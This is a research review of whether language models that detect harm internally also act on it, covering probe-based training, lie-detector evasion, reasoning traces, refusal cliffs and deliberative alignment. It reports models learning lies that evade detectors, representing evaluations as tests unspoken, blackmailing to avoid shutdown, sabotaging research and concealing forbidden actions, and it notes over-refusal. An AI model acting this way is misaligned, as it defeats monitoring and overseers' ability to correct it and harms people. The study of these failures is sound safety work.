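Training with a frozen probe left harm as detectable as before, at 0.88 in Mistral and 0.90 in Llama. Those models still complied with many harmful requests, so the gap between detecting harm and acting on it remained. Training with updated probes made replies much less harmful, and harm was still detectable.

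This shows that the trained models still represent harmful and harmless text differently when they read it. But the probes in the table were tested on existing replies, so the result doesn't establish that a probe would catch harmful replies the trained models write themselves. A model could write harmful text that resembles none of these examples.

The test is also fairly easy to pass, because a harm probe can succeed by detecting wording alone. In the tutorial that turned into a recipe, a fresh probe scored the word "bomb" highest. It may have detected a remaining signal of danger, or just an alarming word in a harmless text.

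Dishonesty is a harder case because the same sentence can be honest or dishonest depending on what the model represents as true. On MASK, the test that measured the gain in honesty, a fresh probe had an AUROC of only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 after it, so the monitor was not good there even before training. The near-perfect scores in the table come from detecting lies that a model told on instruction.

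### When training leads to evasion

Wehner and Fritz found that training on a probe's scores can preserve a harm signal better than training on outputs. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They then used either a frozen probe or a text classifier to select the least and most toxic replies for DPO.

| DPO training | Toxic replies | AUROC of a fresh probe |
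|---|---|---|
| Text classifier chooses | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe chooses | 14% | 0.926 |
| Average of ten probes chooses | 15% | 0.992 |

All three versions improved on the untrained model, which gave toxic replies 23% of the time. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on preferences based on a probe favors keeping the features that the probe reads. They trained each version only once and measured toxicity on only 100 prompts. They also can't tell whether training removed the toxic processing or just stopped it from affecting the output.

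Penalizing the probe's score directly achieved less. When Wehner and Fritz trained the model to imitate toxic comments, its rate of toxic replies rose from 22% to 38%. Adding a frozen probe's score to the loss lowered that to 35%. The penalty opposed the rest of the loss, which rewarded toxic text.

Cundy and Gleave (2025) examined this kind of conflict in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 65,000 examples that each pair an honest answer with a lie. An honest answer earns a reward of 1, a lie the detector catches earns −1, and a lie it misses earns 2. These rewards imitate human raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless a detector flags it.

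If the detector catches a share $p$ of lies, and the model lies without regard to what it misses, the expected reward for a lie is

$$-p + 2(1-p) = 2 - 3p.$$

Lying then brings more reward than honesty only if $p$, the chance that the detector catches a lie, is below one-third. But a model trained by reinforcement learning lied in 93% of its answers even though the detector normally caught 57% of lies. Random lies would have received an average reward of 0.29, so the model must have learned to tell lies that the detector misses.

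Three conditions made the difference between honesty and evasion:

- **The detector's hit rate.** Under reinforcement learning, more than 85% of answers were lies once the detector caught fewer than about three-quarters of the lies in the data. With a detector that caught 95%, the figure was 8%.
- **Exploration.** DPO, which doesn't let the model try out answers of its own, kept lies below 25% for realistic detectors.
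- **The KL penalty.** With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty for moving away from a mostly honest starting model brought the rate of lying close to zero. A weak penalty led to about 90% undetected lies.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* cites a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, as further evidence that the outcome depends on the detector, the training method and regularisation such as a KL penalty.

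Evasion worked differently in these experiments than with the frozen harm probe because Cundy and Gleave's detector always read the original model's activations. The trained model could therefore fool it only through the wording of its answers. Updating a probe to follow shifting activations wouldn't by itself prevent this kind of evasion. A lower threshold would have caught many of the evasive lies, since they scored well above honest answers, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

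The harmfulness experiment broke some of the guidelines that follow from these results, because its models wrote their own replies during training and its probes were far from perfect. One likely reason that updated probes still worked is that the models already tended to comply, but nothing in the loss rewarded harmful replies. In contrast, Cundy and Gleave's model received more reward for lying undetected than for being honest.

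### The dispute over training on internal signals

Many AI safety researchers oppose this kind of training because they want to keep probes for checking finished models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), argues that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the methods they use to analyse how the model reached it. Otherwise, he says, training teaches the model to defeat those methods, and developers lose them when they need them most. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point in 2022, writing that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

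Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains that if a concept helps a model earn reward but a probe penalises it, training could move the concept to another direction or spread it over several, letting the model keep the benefit and avoid the penalty.

The argument became more heated in 2026, partly because of Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Intentional design*, Goodfire set out a plan to use interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each training example. In July it described how its training platform can use probes as rewards, and critics accused it of building the forbidden technique. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* replied that the real danger is training on every reliable monitor, which would leave none to rely on. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* takes a middle position, arguing that training on a stand-in for good behaviour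 can improve behaviour but also partly rewards hidden misbehaviour.

The defenders' best evidence is the harmfulness study, which shows that a new probe can still work after training. Wehner and Fritz's results also count against the idea that training on outputs alone is always safer for monitoring. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that such training can make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring.

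But the critics worry mainly about models that gain something by misbehaving, which the harmfulness study didn't test. Cundy and Gleave did test this, and found that models evaded detection under some conditions. The harmfulness study was also short, with at most 50 updates to models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and a developer might apply much more training.

With enough training, refitting the probe after every update could also leave harm information in a form that no linear probe can read. Training against a frozen probe penalizes one direction, which leaves others for a fresh probe to find, but training against a refitted probe penalizes each new direction in turn. The results give slight evidence of this. The workshop paper reports that a fresh probe could separate harmful from harmless activations at every layer, but in the longer paper some later layers became harder to monitor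 when the probe was retrained from scratch each time.

Steven Byrnes accepts the objection for language models but not for every possible system. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Byrnes points out that training against a probe changes the activations that the probe reads. A system could instead keep its beliefs separate from its desires, as Byrnes thinks the brain does. The probe would read the beliefs, but its score would change only the desires, so training would not directly push the beliefs into a form the probe misses.

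Byrnes later added that this wouldn't remove the problem completely. If the system happened to try a deceptive plan that the probe missed, the reward would still make that plan more likely. Cundy and Gleave's experiments support this. They used the detector only to label answers and never adjusted the model to change what the detector read, but reinforcement learning still produced lies that the detector missed.

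## Training models to reason about harm

Developers can also try to close the knowing-doing gap by training a model to write out why a request is harmful before it responds. This training sets no target for activations, so it avoids the dispute over using probes as training signals. It suits reasoning models, which write out their working in a reasoning trace before their final answer. But some of these models note in the trace that a request is dangerous and then carry it out.

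### What a trace is evidence of

The network generates a reasoning trace token by token, just as it generates the answer. A trace therefore shows whether the output mentions harm, while a probe can find information about harm in the activations that never reaches the text. A trace is more relevant to behaviour than the model's reply to a separate question because it is part of the network's input when the network generates the answer, though the answer doesn't have to depend on it.

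Reasoning traces can leave out things the network represents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). When they applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model represented the conversation as a test, although the model never said so.

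Models may increasingly detect harm without mentioning it in their reasoning traces. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A trace that doesn't mention harm is therefore becoming weaker evidence that the model didn't detect any.

Traces can also give reasons that have little to do with the action. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gave a range of models six moral dilemmas and graded their explanations on Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral development. All the explanations were at the top two stages, which appeal to general principles. But nearly all the models broke the rule in three dilemmas and nearly all followed it in another. The stage of reasoning can't explain that difference, though the specific reasons might.

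### Naming the risk and complying

*Knowing-but-Doing* (Qin, Lian and colleagues, 2026) introduces MD-Trace, a benchmark for diagnosing why models comply with harmful requests in role-play, where a user asks the model to answer as a character. Models behaved more safely when playing benign characters and complied more often when playing malicious ones. The title refers to a failure in which models recognised the risk in their traces but complied anyway.

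The proposed mechanism comes from the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, which describes how people excuse conduct that violates their own standards. The dominant pattern in the models was moral justification, in which they presented a harmful act as serving a worthy purpose, and disregard of consequences was secondary. Qin and colleagues also propose MD-Shield, a defence based on introspection, which reduced successful attacks while keeping the model in character.

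*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a trace that shows a similar pattern. In a fictional scenario, a model learns that a man who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It writes that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but that its main directive is to serve American interests, and it goes ahead.

These patterns describe what the models wrote, and they explain the behaviour only if the justification caused the compliance. If the model was already going to comply, the justification may just be the kind of text that usually comes before a compliant reply.

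### How early the outcome is settled

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that whether a model will refuse is often predictable before any reasoning is visible. Probes fitted to the activation at the first token of the reasoning trace predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.95 in four open reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B). A classifier given only the token itself did little better than chance.

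A predictable outcome could still change during the reasoning. To check this, the researchers cut traces short at various points and sampled eight final answers from each. If $q$ is the share of refusals among the eight, their measure of disagreement is

$$4q(1-q).$$

This value is zero if all eight answers agree and 0.44 if one differs. It would average 0.875 if each answer were a coin flip. After 20% of the trace, the average was already below 0.2 in all four models.

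For 70% to 97% of prompts, the majority outcome was the same whether or not the models were allowed to think. Thinking made three of the models comply with more requests, including harmful ones, and made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more, including harmless ones. No model got better at both refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones.

Many traces switch between sentences that favour refusing and sentences that favour helping, as if weighing the decision. But about 74% of these switches came when at least 95% of the answers sampled from that point already had the same outcome. Some requests are easy, and deciding them early is not a fault, but these results make it risky to assume that a justification in a trace causes what follows.

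### The refusal cliff

Less safe reasoning models can show a different pattern, in which a signal associated with refusal lasts through the reasoning and collapses at the end. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) fitted a probe to the last layer using refusals of AdvBench requests and ordinary replies from UltraChat. They applied it to every token of the reasoning and called its output the refusal score.

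In the poorly aligned models, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off near the value for safer models. It then dropped sharply at the fixed formatting tokens that end the reasoning, just before the answer. Phi and Qwen3 reasoning models showed little or no drop. This may explain why Ri and colleagues found such stable outcomes, since two of their four models came from those families.

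The score is hard to interpret because the probe's two training groups differ in topic as well as in whether the model refuses. A high score during the reasoning may reflect a harmful topic rather than an intention to refuse. In that case, the cliff would resemble the shift from harm to behaviour that Zhao and colleagues found between the instruction token and the template token.

The causal evidence is stronger. Yin and colleagues used the probe to score what each attention head adds to the residual stream at the drop. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered the score. Zeroing the output of 3% of the heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. These heads therefore suppress refusal, much like the last attention layer in Sarvam-30B. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more common, so the reasoning itself seems to contribute to the failure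 in these models.

Removing heads can damage other abilities, so the researchers also tried to fix the problem through fine-tuning. They ranked the examples in a safety dataset by how far the refusal score fell between its plateau and the final answer, then fine-tuned only on the 700 with the largest drops. The models were versions of Llama 8B and Qwen 7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Training examples | Number | JailbreakBench, Llama | JailbreakBench, Qwen | WildJailbreak, Llama | WildJailbreak, Qwen |
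|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| Full dataset | about 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Chosen by keywords | 21,566 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Chosen by a safety classifier | 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Chosen by size of drop | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The percentages are rates of harmful answers. Training on the 700 examples achieved most of the improvement and lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by at most one percentage point, compared with 2.0 to 2.5 points for the full dataset. This fits the view that the models already recognised harm, because so few examples were enough. But the comparison doesn't include 700 random examples, which might have worked as well, and it doesn't measure over-refusal.

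### Deliberative alignment

Deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in December 2024, trains a model's reasoning as well as its replies. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes the procedure. Developers start with harmful and harmless prompts labelled by category, and a written safety policy for each category. A reasoning model receives each prompt with the relevant policy and writes a reasoning trace and a reply. A reward model filters out poor examples. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and train a model to produce the traces and replies without it, often adding reinforcement learning afterwards.

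The supervised stage maximises the probability of both pieces of text, which splits into two parts:

$$\log P(c, r \mid x) = \log P(c \mid x) + \log P(r \mid x, c).$$

The first part rewards the model for writing out the right rule and how it applies. The second rewards a reply that fits the trace, which could teach the model to act on the harm it has identified in writing. But the model can also do well on the second part by ignoring the trace, since the request alone usually determines whether it should refuse. As with ordinary safety training, the loss doesn't specify how the model arrives at its reply internally.

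A follow-up, *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), trained separate versions of the reasoning model Deepthought-8B on direct refusals, on reasoning from detailed safety rules, and on reasoning from simple rules with example cases. In one example, all three versions refused the same harmful request, but the one trained on direct refusals gave no reasons. The refusal alone doesn't show which training a model had.

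In OpenAI's version the model can learn from its own reasoning, but later studies often use a stronger model as the teacher. Pathmanathan and Huang tested this with student models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The students still gave some unsafe replies. But when the researchers sampled eight replies to each prompt, many of the prompts that had produced a failure led to safe replies more than half the time. All eight replies start from the same activations for the prompt, so whether a reply was safe must have depended partly on chance differences in the text the model wrote.

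Unsafe replies also kept the student's activations closer to those of the original model. Choosing the least similar of the eight replies reduced attack success by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks, although scores on maths and general knowledge fell by 8% and 11%. Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the unsafe replies to behaviour left over from the original model. That is plausible, but safe replies would differ more from the original model even if they were wrong, because safe replies resemble the text the student was trained to write.

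Ri and colleagues are less optimistic about such methods. The training-based defences they tested mostly pushed models toward over-refusal and did not meaningfully increase the share of reasoning that affected the outcome.

### Teaching Claude why

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic study models that act on their own, such as an agent reading a company's email. In earlier tests, models including Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame gaps in safety training, which for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They suggest that in unfamiliar situations, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous AI.

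A test about sabotaging cancer research supports this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The harm was the same under every name, so the name probably affected the model's response to the harm more than its ability to recognise it.

The researchers then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of fictional dilemma: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

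| Training data | Size, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also discusses its ethics and values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The most useful comparison is between the second and third rows. The AI behaves well in every example of both datasets, so good actions alone don't explain the difference. The researchers produced the better replies by giving a model instructions about ethics, then removed those instructions before training. "Reasoning" here means the explanation in the reply, since they had turned off the hidden reasoning trace.

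The advice data are less like the test, because a user faces the difficult choice and the AI only gives advice. Claude wrote each reply and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19%, almost as high as with no training, so the content of the advice mattered more than its format.

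In other experiments, the researchers trained a base model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then on ordinary chat data. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories just showed an AI handling a difficult conversation well, and none were about blackmail. They also narrated the character's reasons, so the model could learn from those as well as the actions. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of unneeded tools to ordinary safety chats also helped, but less.

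### How far the training carries over

Training on cases like the three test dilemmas reduced misbehaviour in those dilemmas but not on separate automated audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on an older version of those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included synthetic dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The two models also differ in other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

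Lindsey, also at Anthropic, wrote seven months later that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions incidents, including some in which AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, which shows that some training carries over to some very different tests, but it suggests that success on those tests is a poor guide to how a model will behave everywhere else.

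### Whether the link itself gets stronger

Training can improve a model's behaviour by strengthening the link between recognising harm and acting on it, by strengthening the recognition itself, or by making the model more cautious about everything. Suppose a model declines to act with probability $\sigma(ah + c)$, where $h$ is its harm signal, $a$ is the strength of the link and $c$ is its general caution. For harmless tasks, $h$ is 0. Before training, let $a = 2$, $c = -2$ and $h = 1$ for harmful tasks.

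| What training changes | Declines harmful tasks | Declines harmless tasks | Harm signal | Effect of adding 1 to the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 12% | 1 | +2 |
| Link, $a = 5$ | 95% | 12% | 1 | +5 |
| Recognition, $h = 2.5$ | 95% | 12% | 2.5 | +2 |
| Caution, $c = 1$ | 95% | 73% | 1 | +2 |

The last column gives the change in $ah + c$. Testing a model on harmless tasks reveals general caution, but researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whether training strengthened the model's recognition of harm or the link between recognising harm and declining. To separate the two, they would need to measure the harm signal before and after training, then add the same amount of it to both models and compare how much more often each declines. They would also have to refit the harm direction after training and use a random direction as a control.

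Kutasov and colleagues measured behaviour, and they acknowledge that they can't fully explain the mechanisms behind several of their findings. Nguyen and colleagues compared training methods in smaller models and found some evidence that training with reasoning changes the internal process that leads to refusal. But that change doesn't necessarily strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing.

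A model trained to discuss ethics before acting may also behave better because its own words make a harmful action less likely to follow, just as forcing the web agents to open with "I can't" made them refuse. Researchers could test this by giving the original and trained models the same written reasoning and comparing what they do next. If both behave alike, training mainly changed what the model writes. If the trained model still declines more often, even when it must act without writing anything first, training changed more than the model's writing.

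These tests would also need to check whether the model represents the scenario as a test, because it might behave well only for that reason. The method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could help identify such cases, even when the trace never mentions a test.
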